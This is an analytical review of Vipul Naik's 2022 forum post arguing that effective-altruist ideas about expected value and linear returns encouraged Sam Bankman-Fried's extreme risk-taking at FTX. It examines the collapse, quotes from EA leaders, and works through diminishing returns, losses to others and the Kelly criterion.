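# Vipul Naik's post on Sam Bankman-Fried, expected value and extreme risk-taking

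## What the post claims and what it leaves aside

Vipul Naik's *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* (2022) is an essay about why Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took such large risks, and how far the effective altruism (EA) movement gave him reasons to take them. People in the movement try to find and act on the ways of doing the most good with the money or time they have, and Bankman-Fried was one of its best-known donors. Naik posted the essay on the movement's online forum on 13 November 2022, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

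Naik holds a PhD in mathematics from the University of Chicago. When he wrote the post, he was head of data science at Equator Therapeutics, a drug discovery startup. He had previously worked at the tech startup LiftIgniter and at The Arena Group, the media company that bought it. These details come from the notes to Clearer Thinking's *The FTX catastrophe* (2022), a podcast episode he appeared on two weeks after the post. Naik says more than once that he knows very little about how FTX or Alameda did business. He discloses "indirect associations" with Bankman-Fried and his companies but doesn't describe them. He says he sees no conflict of interest and leaves readers free to discount what he writes.

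He also warns that he skipped his usual polishing because the subject was urgent and he expected to gain more from readers' corrections than from another draft. By July 2025 the post had 73 points (the forum's tally of votes) and 17 comments. That was a modest score for that week. A personal statement on FTX by the philosopher William MacAskill, a key figure in EA, was posted a day earlier and had 289 points and 144 comments.

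### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried controlled two companies. Alameda Research, which he founded in 2017, was a hedge fund that traded cryptocurrency. FTX, founded in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited money to buy and sell cryptocurrencies. By 2022 they were trading around $10–15 billion a day. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and also its main market maker, which meant it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. In return, FTX gave Alameda a large line of credit and let its account run negative.

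Customers' money reached Alameda in two ways, according to trial evidence recounted in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the federal appeals court ruling that upheld Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction. Some customers believed they were paying into FTX when their money went into Alameda's bank account. Alameda could also take money directly from the exchange. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into FTX's code that let Alameda withdraw without limit, and these gave it a credit line of $65 billion.

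Most of Alameda's assets were cryptocurrencies. Late in 2021 its assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion. By June 2022 the falling market had cut that margin to about $10 billion, and lenders called in some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money. On 2 November a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them all, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy.

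The sentencing judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. On one measure, customers have since got their money back. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) puts cumulative payments at 105% of customers' allowed claims, though some claims remain in dispute. The bankruptcy court valued those claims at the prices of 11 November 2022, near the bottom of the crash, so a customer who had held bitcoin on FTX missed the later rise. Part of the recovery came from lucky investments, and the journalist Molly White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, singles out FTX's early stake in the AI company Anthropic.

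Kaplan gave Bankman-Fried no credit for any of this. Banking Dive quotes him comparing the case to that of a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins. He was talking about sentencing, but the same point applies to judging Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk. Whether a bet was good depends on the odds and stakes when the gambler placed it, not on whether he won.

### What Naik could know on 13 November

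Naik had much less information. For the facts, he pointed readers to a list of questions and answers that another forum member had posted that morning, and he was paying for work on a timeline of the collapse. The press reports that Clearer Thinking lists include a Reuters story, dated the same day as the post, that reported at least $1 billion in missing client funds, an eighth of the customer losses that Kaplan later found. Press reports on a bankruptcy filing, which began on 17 November, four days after the post, first revealed that Alameda had lent Bankman-Fried $1 billion personally and that FTX had been badly mismanaged.

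On this basis, Naik judged that fraud and deception had "likely" happened. He thought the trigger was one big loan of customers' money that FTX made to bail out Alameda. Without the loan, he thought, Alameda might well have failed anyway and brought down FTX too, but with less pain for depositors. He called the bailout "a kind of endgame" and proposed to look further back, at the attitude to risk that had led Bankman-Fried to that point.

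*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the sentence, dates the scheme to defraud customers from 2019 to 2022, which contradicts the picture of a single late rescue. It says the money went on investments, political donations and real estate as well as on Alameda's loans. Naik describes a man with a taste for very large bets who gets into difficulty and commits fraud only at the end. If customers' money was flowing to Alameda for years, the bets and the fraud happened at the same time, and it is much harder to discuss Bankman-Fried's risk-taking separately from his taking of other people's money. Naik could not have known this two days after the bankruptcy, but it limits how much the post can explain.

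### Expected value and risk

The argument uses three terms from economics and decision theory. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Utility* is how good an outcome is by the chooser's own standard, rather than how much money it brings. Someone who is *risk-neutral* about money ranks gambles only by the expected amount of money, however widely the outcomes vary.

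Suppose someone offers a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10% chance of $15 million. Naik quotes these figures from 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice. The gamble pays $1.5 million on average (0.1 × $15 million), so a risk-neutral person takes it.

Most people would not, and they have a good reason. Money has *diminishing returns* for someone who spends it on herself: each further dollar does less good than the one before. A common way to model this is to let utility grow with the logarithm of wealth, so that going from $100,000 to $1 million is worth as much as going from $1 million to $10 million. Naik mentions this model and calls it probably inaccurate, but it is good enough to show the effect. For a person who starts with $100,000 in savings, the two options come out as follows:

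- The certain million: log₁₀(1,100,000) ≈ 6.04
- The gamble: 0.9 × log₁₀(100,000) + 0.1 × log₁₀(15,100,000) ≈ 5.22

She should take the million, because on this model the gamble is worth only about as much to her as $65,000 in cash.

Both of these people maximise an expected value, the first of dollars and the second of utility. So maximising expected value does not by itself require taking wild risks with money. To justify such risks, one also needs to assume *linear returns*, meaning that twice the money does twice the good at any scale.

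Naik sets out an argument from EA for something close to that premise. Donors are spending on the world's problems rather than on themselves, and those problems are so large that they can absorb almost any sum one person could give, so doubling a donation should roughly double the good it does. This matters most for people who are *earning to give*, which means taking a high-paying career to donate much of the income, as Bankman-Fried did. 80,000 Hours offered its readers the same gamble with every figure multiplied by a thousand and the winnings going to charity, and advised them to take it.

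### The two claims

Naik's Claim 1 is that Bankman-Fried engages in extreme risk-taking, and that this is a "crude approximation to the idea of expected value maximization", which Naik qualifies with "as perceived by him". This qualification and the word "crude" make the claim easier to defend than it first looks, because Naik is describing the rule Bankman-Fried thought he was following. A reader can accept that and still hold that a competent calculation would have shown that he should stop. Naik leans that way himself. Towards the end, he suggests that the risks were probably a mistake even for someone who cared only about altruistic impact.

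Claim 2 is that at least part of the motivation for the risk-taking came from ideas in effective altruism (EA), particularly specific points made by EA leaders, including people at 80,000 Hours. Naik hedges this claim too. He grants that personality probably explains much of what Bankman-Fried did, but insists that the evidence doesn't rule out EA ideas as a catalyst. This is a weak claim, because EA ideas could have been part of Bankman-Fried's motivation and still have made little difference to what he did. Near the end of the post, Naik goes further. He imagines a world in which EA had not pushed earning to give, ambition and linear returns, and thinks Bankman-Fried would likely have stopped much earlier. That is a causal claim, and it needs much more support than Claim 2 as officially worded.

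Naik argues almost entirely for the second claim. He says he "won't really provide much direct justification" for the first, that Bankman-Fried took extreme risks. He cites a summary by another forum user, Kerry Vaughan, press coverage by Axios, and an essay on FTX by the finance writer Byrne Hobart, and adds that his case for Claim 2 also supports Claim 1 indirectly. That support is only partial, because the case for Claim 2 consists mostly of interviews in which Bankman-Fried talks about risk and EA figures agree with him. The interviews are good evidence of what he believed, or at least of what he wanted an audience to think he believed. They don't show that he ran his companies that way, and Naik has already said that he knows little about how the companies ran. The plainest part of the thesis therefore has the least support in the post. With FTX in ruins, few readers that week would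 have asked for proof, but theft or bad bookkeeping can also cause a collapse.

### What Naik does not claim

Naik lists three things he is not claiming, and critics of the post need to get them right.

Naik thinks EA creates fewer incentives for deception and dishonesty than most groups do. He objects to encouragement to take risks, and to a framework of expected value that "naively encourages this". Later in the post, he cites the psychologist Dan Ariely's claim that people lie more readily, and with less inner conflict, when charity gets the money, and wonders whether something similar made Bankman-Fried more convincing. He suggests this tentatively. He had not checked the research, and he mentions allegations of fake data in another of Ariely's experiments. He also does not blame EA for any such effect, because the movement's explicit statements put more weight on integrity than most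 people do.

Naik still finds much of the logic about risk, expected value and altruism fairly sound, and he does not claim that the basic arguments are completely wrong or that the collapse has fully invalidated them. He thinks the events should move people some way towards caution, but admits that he has not worked out how far. He does not address one difficulty, which is that a single failure is weak evidence against Bankman-Fried's advice. Bankman-Fried told would-be donors to choose paths that would probably fail, because the rare successes would be so large, so one failure is about what donors who follow it should expect. But the collapse did show a type of failure that the advice had left out, in which the risk-taker ends up with nothing and his customers also lose billions.

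Finally, Naik says that some of the dangers of encouraging risk deserved more attention before the collapse, even given what people knew then. He does not claim that they should have been fully obvious. The collapse was new information, and he thinks anyone's model of the world should change somewhat because of it.

Naik leaves aside whether EA leaders should have predicted what happened at FTX, or had prior indications of Bankman-Fried's character, because other threads were already arguing about it. He still quotes a comment by Oliver Habryka, another forum member, who had warned colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, and uses it to suggest why nobody managed to check Bankman-Fried's riskier decisions.

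Given these limits, it is fairly clear what evidence would support or undermine the post. Public statements can show what doctrine Bankman-Fried professed and which EA figures endorsed it. Whether the doctrine is sound depends on mathematics and on how much good the next billion dollars can do. Neither of the post's claims depends on the answer, but Naik's stated purpose does, because he wants people to reassess the philosophy as well as the man who quoted it. The doctrine's influence on Bankman-Fried is the hardest to establish. It requires testimony from people who watched him make decisions, because someone who already loves large bets may adopt a philosophy that recommends them and sound the same in an interview as someone it had persuaded.

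## What Bankman-Fried and effective altruist leaders said about risk

### Advice to students at Stanford

Naik begins his case for Claim 2 with a fireside chat that Bankman-Fried gave to Stanford EA, a student group. He transcribes two passages from the video but gives no date for the talk.

In one of them, Bankman-Fried tells students who might earn to give that a few people make enormous sums and most make little by comparison. He says a would-be donor should therefore look for the path that makes the most money on average, and should expect it to fail. If a student thinks the odds of reaching the target are above 30%, "you're almost certainly not being ambitious enough". He says the median amount a student can eventually donate should very likely be zero, or close to it. The average can still be large. If nine founders in ten donate nothing and the tenth donates $100 million, the median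 donation is zero and the average is $10 million. Bankman-Fried sees "no special virtue" in making sure of some impact, because "this stuff is linear".

In the other passage, the moderator asks for concrete advice. Bankman-Fried recalls a friend, Gary, who built bitcoin trading bots in 2012, made a little money and got distracted. The two later founded Alameda. He thinks they should have dropped everything for bitcoin in 2012, even given what they knew then. He advises students to take an opportunity that looks far better than the alternatives on some "weird expected value calculation", and to try something else if it fails.

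He did urge some caution, saying that the rule about the median holds "more often than not" and that a plan should still look as though it could plausibly work. But both warnings concern only the student. The advice assumes a *zero floor*, meaning that a failed gamble can at worst leave the gambler with nothing to donate, which is roughly true for a student with a startup idea. Naik heard the talk soon after it came out, found nothing clearly wrong with it, and became slightly more willing to take risks himself.

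### The 80,000 Hours interview

Rob Wiblin, then head of research at 80,000 Hours, recorded its interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* in February 2022 and released it on 14 April. He asked why Bankman-Fried had taken such a high-risk approach to doing good. In the transcript, Bankman-Fried replies that good has no diminishing returns, since "more good is more good". He then asks whether money does, and says he doesn't know exactly. But fighting a single tropical disease can use a billion dollars a year, so he guesses that donors could spend at least $100 billion overall before they risked running out of good uses for it.

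Wiblin then went further than Bankman-Fried had, saying that in doing good "you don't hit declining returns like that at all", or at least not at the scale of one person's fortune, so "you kind of want to just be risk neutral". He imagined someone staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. This would be "madness" for a person spending on himself, he said, but "it's not so crazy" for an altruist, and might be "an even bet". Bankman-Fried said he completely agreed. The gamble is indeed worth exactly $10 billion on average, so a risk-neutral donor would be indifferent to it, and a donor with even slightly diminishing returns should refuse it.

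Two of his other answers matter for Claim 1. He said that before launching FTX, he gave it a 20% chance of being "at all successful", and that he was the most optimistic person at the company. He thought it was worth trying anyway because the big exchanges earned a few billion dollars a year. Wiblin later asked how likely he was to end up giving away less than $1 billion. Bankman-Fried put the chance below 10%, and said "something real bad would have to happen". He saw a 50% chance of giving away more than $50 billion.

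That second forecast, made nine months before FTX filed for bankruptcy, fits badly with the Stanford advice. Someone who keeps staking his whole fortune at even odds has a 75% chance of losing it within two bets. Either Bankman-Fried did not think he was still making such bets, or he badly misjudged them.

The episode's written summary called Bankman-Fried's preference for a 10% chance of $15 billion over a certain $1 billion "totally rational but rarely seen".

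### The other endorsements

Benjamin Todd, founder and president of 80,000 Hours, published *Be more ambitious* on its site on 12 November 2021, according to the reading list in the EA Forum's *Ambition*. He held up Bankman-Fried as someone who had taken the idea of becoming a billionaire more seriously than 99% of readers. He also argued that a 2% chance of $10 billion is about 20 times as good as a certain $10 million if the money goes to charity. That is correct only if each extra dollar does as much good as the last, all the way up to $10 billion.

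Naik objects that the backup plans in the article protect only the person taking the risk. Todd advised readers to build up savings, look after their health and keep a route back to their old life, as Bill Gates did by arranging to be able to return to Harvard. He offered no comparable protection for customers, employees, or charities that had come to depend on a donor. The objection is accurate about the backup plans but a little unfair to the article, because Todd also told readers to modify or eliminate any option that might do serious harm to the world, and said that most of the time they should avoid such projects.

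Naik doesn't mention the bigger flaw in Todd's warning that attempts to do good can make things much worse. Todd contrasted such attempts with startups and investing, where he said the worst case is normally losing the original investment and the risk is "naturally capped". Someone running an exchange could have read the warning carefully and concluded that it didn't apply to them.

Naik's last example is MacAskill's interview with the YouTuber Ali Abdaal, Deep Dive's *Moral Philosopher Will MacAskill on What We Owe The Future* (11 August 2022). Abdaal had about three million subscribers. MacAskill said that doubling that number would do little for Abdaal's own well-being, but that if Abdaal wanted to have an impact, six million would be "probably about twice as good". He added that this was a first approximation and "maybe not exactly" right.

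This exchange is the weakest of Naik's examples. He introduces it as evidence that MacAskill wants altruists to take on more risk, but in the quoted passage MacAskill talks only about scale. The claim that an audience's value grows in proportion to its size would be a premise in an argument for gambling, but MacAskill doesn't propose a gamble, and he is talking about subscribers rather than money.

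### The gamble with the Earth

The best-known statement of Bankman-Fried's view, which isn't in the post, comes from Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen recorded on 6 January 2022 and released in March. Bankman-Fried confirmed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. Cowen then asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried replied, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about."

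Cowen then offered Bankman-Fried a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried raised two caveats. The second Earth must not be somewhere humanity would have colonised anyway, and in practice nobody could know that these were the odds. He then agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen asked whether continuing to play wouldn't lead to nonexistence through the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a game has an unlimited expected value although the player will almost always win little. Bankman-Fried replied that it wouldn't necessarily, and that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

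He never quite says that he would go on playing forever, but he doesn't decline either, and he defends the result.

Unlike everything in Naik's post, the game has welfare itself as its stakes, so diminishing returns to money don't apply. A donor could agree with Bankman-Fried about the Earth and still refuse to bet $10 billion, because the second $10 billion would do less good than the first. Bankman-Fried came close to conceding that point about money in the same interview. He told Cowen that he could see billions of dollars a year being "spent extremely effectively", but that EA would need new ways of spending before it could use all the money it was going to have.

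### Yglesias's criticism and Wiblin's correction

After the bankruptcy, the writer Matthew Yglesias criticized the episode summary in *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He accepted the reasoning for small sums. If 100 donors each choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, charities can expect $150 million instead of $100 million. But he thought the reasoning failed for one donor with billions to spend on grants, community-building and political advocacy, where returns clearly diminish. He added that instability is harmful, because people avoid joining projects that may vanish, and work is wasted if the project ends. He thought it was bad that Bankman-Fried held this view of risk and worse that others repeated it as "sound EA doctrine".

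Some months earlier, Bankman-Fried had also told Yglesias over dinner that someone as rich as himself should be indifferent to a double-or-nothing bet at even odds. Yglesias thought this was an off-the-record scoop until he found that Bankman-Fried had been saying it publicly. So Bankman-Fried wasn't saying it only for podcast audiences, though he was also trying to recruit Yglesias for a new publication and may have wanted to impress him.

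On 25 November 2022, twelve days after Naik's post, Wiblin (2022) said in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* that he "entirely" agreed with Yglesias. He said he had written the summary quickly to explain Bankman-Fried's views and had made them sound like his own. He described calling the approach "totally rational" as "somewhere between an oversimplification and an error". He argued that a foundation with $15 billion for the niche causes Bankman-Fried favoured would multiply their funding by two to five, and that its last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as its first. Wiblin leaned towards the certain $1 billion, though he would still give up a certain $1 million for a 10% chance of $15 million. He also regretted not asking in the interview about gambles that could leave the world worse off than doing nothing.

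A commenter asked Wiblin why he had published risk neutrality about dollars as rational if he now called it "severely misguided". Wiblin answered that he had held his cautious view for as long as he could remember, and that by "totally rational" he had meant thinking in terms of expected value, not that donors should maximise expected dollars. The summary's wording partly supports him. It defines expected value as probability times "the goodness of the outcome", which is correct and leaves room for diminishing returns. But its advice to "swing for the fences" follows only if fifteen times the money does roughly fifteen times as much good.

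According to the body of the correction, the summary blurred the line between host and guest. But in the recording, Wiblin himself proposed risk neutrality and the $10 billion gamble, and the correction doesn't quote his remarks about risk. He addressed the passage only after another commenter quoted it, calling it "pretty cringe" and attributing it to unscripted speech. He said he had noticed at once that the gamble offered no expected gain but couldn't think of better numbers on the spot. He added that he had been thinking of ordinary listeners, almost none of whom would ever have $1 billion to give away.

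I find no reason in any of this to doubt that Wiblin privately knew about diminishing returns.

### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours acknowledged in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it had celebrated Bankman-Fried and had written about encouraging him to earn to give. It began removing him from its site as a positive example. The podcast episode and its transcript are still online, under a note of 17 November 2022 withdrawing the endorsement. Wiblin recorded a new introduction on 1 December, and a link to his correction has replaced the "totally rational" paragraphs in the podcast description.

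In May 2023, 80,000 Hours (2023) announced broader changes. Its page on earning to give now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example, and it had toned down its language about maximising. It also advised readers to generally seek upsides only after limiting downsides "for both yourself and the world". Its staff disagreed on some details but generally found it plausible that his embrace of "naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions behind the collapse. This admission is notable because Naik criticises 80,000 Hours more than any other organisation, though its staff had no inside knowledge of those decisions.

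In the current version of *Be more ambitious*, 80,000 Hours rejects complete risk neutrality, puts harm to the world ahead of personal setbacks, and warns that success in finance or politics may corrupt people. It has removed the line about naturally capped risk. The new example about large sums makes an oddly weak claim, that swapping a certain $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion is not obviously a good idea. Both options are worth $2 billion on average, so even a risk-neutral donor would have no reason to swap. The 2022 summary was wrong about the harder case, in which the gamble has the higher average, and the current article doesn't settle it. 80,000 Hours still advises readers to aim a little too high rather than too low once they have limited the downsides.

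### Statements and decisions

These sources show that Bankman-Fried said repeatedly that he believed in the doctrine, and that prominent people in effective altruism praised it or argued along similar lines. Naik was looking for enthusiasm about risk when he chose the passages, but he quotes at length and keeps most of the qualifications.

The dates of these endorsements are a problem for Claim 2. By the end of 2019 Bankman-Fried had founded both companies and, according to prosecutors, begun the fraud, but the endorsements all come from November 2021 or later. Even the Twitter thread that Naik links to, in which Bankman-Fried defends bigger bets than a standard betting rule allows, dates from 2020. Praise from people he respected might have encouraged him to continue, but it can't have led him to start. Naik needs earlier influences to explain that. The ideas are old enough, since Wiblin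 traces writing by Paul Christiano and Brian Tomasik on altruists and financial risk back to 2013. But as Naik notes, Christiano was discussing investments, and Bankman-Fried applied the reasoning to his whole career.

Much of the advice also concerns students risking a few years and a salary, which is different from the owner of an exchange taking risks that could lose other people's deposits.

Of these statements, the story of FTX's launch comes closest to describing an actual business decision. Even there, about three years after the launch, Wiblin spelled out the expected-value calculation in his question, and Bankman-Fried agreed that it was "basically right". The decision to start a company that would probably fail is also very different from the decision to repay Alameda's lenders with customers' money.

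## Whether the argument for risk-neutral giving holds

The case for risk-neutral giving starts from the size of the world's problems. In a 2020 Twitter thread, reproduced in the LessWrong essay *On Kelly and altruism*, Bankman-Fried said that malaria killed 400,000 people a year and that saving one of them cost about $5,000, so donors could spend $2 billion a year on malaria alone. He then added other diseases, global warming, animal welfare and nuclear safety, and reached a total in the trillions of dollars.

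On this view, problems that large give any one donor linear returns, so he should maximise the expected amount of money.

Paul Christiano's *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (2013), which deals only with investments, makes a more modest argument. Christiano's "knee-jerk response" was that an altruist should be risk-neutral, because one person's savings are tiny compared with those of all the world's philanthropists. He added that he might revise this if he were a very unusual philanthropist, with few others funding the same causes, a description that fairly fit Bankman-Fried by 2022.

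Naik suspects three mistakes in Bankman-Fried's version of the argument. He thinks that returns diminish, that failure can be much worse than having nothing to give, and that Bankman-Fried overrated his chances of success.

### Diminishing returns on billions

Consider again the choice between $1 billion for charity and a 10% chance of $15 billion. A simple way to model diminishing returns is to let the good done grow as money raised to some power *a*. Returns are linear when *a* is 1, and they diminish faster as *a* gets smaller. The gamble does more good on average when

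0.1 × 15^*a* > 1, which means *a* > log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85.

At that exponent, doubling a donation does 80% more good. So a donor can accept the gamble without believing in strictly linear returns, but has to believe in something fairly close. How close depends on the odds:

| Gamble with the whole sum | Average gain in money | Extra good that doubling the money must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 15 times as much | 50% | 80% |
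| 60% chance of double | 20% | 67% |
| 51% chance of double | 2% | 96% |

Naik thinks Bankman-Fried would have done better to stop once he could set aside $1 billion for charity, since that was enough to start a pattern of giving that other donors could continue. He calls this view tricky to justify and doesn't try to. One commenter thought it was easy to justify because the projects were exploratory and longtermist (aimed at improving the far future), and the funders had found it hard to expand quickly without enough talented people or ways to vet proposals.

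That is better evidence about how quickly a foundation can spend money well than about how much it can spend well in total, because a foundation that can't spend $1 billion well this year might be able to over ten years. Bankman-Fried also told the Stanford students that the longer he looked for things to fund, the more he found.

But even a patient donor should expect each extra dollar to do somewhat less good. Sarah Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, points out that anyone giving away billions has to fund many projects, some better than others. Tomasik makes a similar point about new charities, whose first few employees may be far better qualified than the people they could hire later. Constantin concludes that $2 billion does less than twice as much good as $1 billion. She is surely right, but whether to gamble depends on how much less. If each doubling of the money did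 90% more good, a donor should still take the 10% chance of $15 billion but refuse the 51% coin flip.

*Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), a blog post, objects that Bankman-Fried's giving didn't fit his theory. His foundation, the FTX Future Fund, committed $160 million to a range of causes. A donor who believed in linear returns would have found the best charity and given it everything. A defender could answer that returns diminish within each charity but not across all of them, because the next project is about as good as the last. This is hard to reconcile with a remark by Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, cited by Naik, that a single funder may have relatively few good grants to make. The fund therefore let a larger number of outsiders choose some of its grants.

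Whether the argument holds depends largely on how much other people give to the same causes. In the thread, Bankman-Fried let the value of his money grow as the logarithm of the sum of his wealth and $1 trillion. With a baseline that large, his own billions have almost linear returns. *On Kelly and altruism* argues that if the aim is to make the total given to charity grow, the baseline should be the size of the donor pool rather than the size of the problem. If value grows as the logarithm of all the money going to a cause, the 10% chance of $15 billion beats the sure $1 billion only when other donors are providing more than about $11.5 billion. Wiblin's estimate that $15 billion would multiply the funding of Bankman-Fried's favoured causes by two to five implies that others were providing between about $4 billion and $15 billion, and the sure $1 billion is the better choice over most of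 that range.

### Losses below zero

Naik points out that people developed this way of thinking about risk mainly for managing their own savings. He guesses that Bankman-Fried, consciously or not, rounded "going negative" to zero, because either way he would have nothing to donate.

Suppose a donor owns a firm worth $5 billion and can make a bet with a 60% chance of doubling its value and a 40% chance of wiping it out. The firm would then be worth $6 billion on average, so the bet gains $1 billion. Now suppose that failure also costs customers $8 billion, roughly what FTX's customers lost. That subtracts $3.2 billion on average (0.4 × $8 billion), so the bet loses $2.2 billion overall. It is a bad bet whenever failure would cost others more than $2.5 billion.

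This sum counts a dollar lost by a customer the same as a dollar lost by a charity, and a committed believer in earning to give may disagree. If a donated dollar does more than 3.2 times as much good as a dollar in a customer's account, the bet looks worthwhile again, and many effective altruists think the best charities easily exceed that. So counting the customers' losses may not be enough to stop such a person from taking the bet. He would also need to count other harms, or to accept that he may not stake other people's money without their consent, whatever the sum comes to.

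A commenter on Naik's post raised one of those other harms. The commenter said that Bankman-Fried had left out the effect of failure on the popularity of EA and utilitarianism, and that this could have "almost infinite negative utility" if people turned against work on preventing human extinction. "Almost infinite" is too strong, since it would rule out nearly any risk by anyone with a public profile. But the harm is real, and it falls on charitable work itself, so the believer can't discount it as he might discount customers' losses. In the example above, if failure scared other donors out of giving $2.5 billion, that alone would cancel the expected gain.

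Winning bets can also harm people, because a trader's profit is often someone else's loss. A commenter on *On Kelly and altruism* asked who was on the other side of these bets and what they would have done with the money. The author agreed that trading costs and harm to others could together outweigh the good done by the donations.

### Overestimated odds

Naik's third suspicion is that someone who thinks he has a 30% chance of success probably has much less. Suppose a bet costs $1 billion and pays $5 billion if it succeeds. At a 30% chance, it returns $1.5 billion on average, well above its cost. If the true chance is 15%, it returns only $750 million on average, and the donor should refuse it.

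Bankman-Fried's advice to students to seek out long shots made overestimates more likely, because a person who picks the option with the highest of many rough estimates will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

Bankman-Fried's own forecasts are mixed evidence for Naik's diagnosis. For three years, his estimate of FTX's chances at launch looked far too low. His later confidence that he would give away at least $1 billion fits the diagnosis much better.

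### How much to stake

The *Kelly criterion* is a rule for sizing repeated bets so that money grows as fast as possible in the long run. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. If a bet wins with probability *p* and pays *b* dollars for each dollar staked, the fraction of one's money to stake is

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

For a double-or-nothing bet (*b* = 1), this means staking 20% of one's money at a 60% chance of winning and only 2% at a 51% chance. Each bet multiplies one's money by some factor, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Over many bets, the average logarithm of these factors settles near its expected value, so the stake with the highest expected logarithm gives the fastest long-run growth.

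In the 2020 thread, Bankman-Fried imagined having $100,000 and a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times his stake. Kelly's formula gives a stake of about $10,000. He said he would bet "more like $50k", because his utility was closer to linear. He wouldn't bet everything, because if he lost he could never bet again.

Staking half every round wouldn't ruin him. Over a long series of these bets, his money would typically grow by about 26% a round, compared with about 81% for someone following Kelly. It would shrink in the long run only if he staked more than about 62% each time. So he was too pessimistic when he warned that anyone who kept staking much more than $10,000 would "probably blow out". The thread was also about a bet offered only once, and the long-run argument for Kelly has little bearing on a single bet.

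Someone who stakes everything on a 51% double-or-nothing bet ten times in a row has a 0.51¹⁰ chance of avoiding ruin, or about 1 in 840. If he does, he has 1,024 times his starting money, so his average result is 1.22 times what he began with. The Kelly bettor, who stakes 2% each time, gains only 0.4% on average but is almost sure to keep most of his money. A strictly risk-neutral person would still stake everything. Elm Wealth (2026), a wealth manager, draws the same contrast with an investment in which it expects typical investors to put 0.1% to 1% of their wealth, while someone who maximised expected wealth would put in all of it.

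Kelly's rule also shows how much overestimating the odds can hurt a bettor. If he thinks his chance of winning a double-or-nothing bet is 60% when it is really 55%, he will stake 20% of his money instead of 10%, and his money will stop growing.

### A mistake or a preference

A professional gambler who comments on the EA Forum as creedofhubris objected that Kelly's rule doesn't depend on having logarithmic utility, and quoted Kelly's statement that the reason for it "has nothing to do with the value function". That is correct, and Bankman-Fried's thread made it unclear. The gambler also said that betting above Kelly reduces long-term results even for someone with linear utility. Betting above Kelly does reduce the typical result, but it doesn't reduce the average, as the ten all-in bets show.

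Another commenter replied that Bankman-Fried wanted to average over parallel-universe versions of himself instead of over successive bets by one person. That is a good account of what expected value measures. The measure is most useful to a charity when many donors make separate bets. Yglesias's 100 donors, each taking a separate 10% chance of $15 million, are like those parallel versions, so charities receive something near the average. When one donor makes the whole bet, the amount charities receive depends on a single outcome.

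Constantin goes further and accuses Bankman-Fried of being wrong by his own standards. He treated Kelly betting as a matter of taste, but in the long run it almost certainly leaves a person richer than any other way of sizing the same bets. She says that all-in betting has the higher average only because of scenarios with zero probability, and that it is absurd to base a decision on them.

Two readers corrected her mathematics. She had written that the sum of the logarithms converges to *n* times its expected value, where *n* is the number of bets. Only the sum divided by *n* converges, while the sum itself keeps spreading out. The error doesn't change the growth rate. The other correction is more serious, because outcomes with zero probability add nothing to an expected value, so they can't explain why all-in betting has the higher average. After any finite number of bets, an unbroken winning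 streak has a small but nonzero probability of 0.51ⁿ and multiplies the money by 2ⁿ. The average, 1.02ⁿ, therefore keeps growing while the chance of having anything left shrinks towards zero.

Once this is fixed, the accusation of error mostly fails. Someone who values money linearly and will face a fixed number of favourable bets maximises expected utility by betting everything on each one. Critics therefore have to dispute either the linear valuation or the belief that the odds are favourable. Constantin also treats betting above Kelly like betting everything, saying that both imply taking bets virtually certain to end in ruin, but the $50,000 stake is a counterexample.

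Naik is more convincing about the launch of FTX, which Bankman-Fried offered as an example of his appetite for risk. A 20% chance of building an enormously profitable company is attractive to almost any selfish founder who can live for a year without an income, so taking it requires no special theory about altruism.

Constantin's account of Naik is only half fair. She names him as the example of people who disagree with her about keeping calculated risks and big ambitions. Naik does think EA encouraged risk too much, but he also says Bankman-Fried's advice makes a lot of sense for someone trying out a startup idea with a safety net, which is close to her own position.

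### The best case for risk neutrality

Another LessWrong essay, *Extreme risk neutrality isn’t always wrong*, describes a town where all 1,024 residents have a fatal parasite. One gold coin cures one resident, picked at random, and the donor has a single coin. The pharmacist offers a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, which the donor can repeat as often as he likes. Each resident has a 1 in 1,024 chance of living if the donor buys one cure, but a 1 in 840 chance if he stakes everything each time until he can save the whole town. Every resident therefore has a reason to want him to gamble, though they will probably all die if he does.

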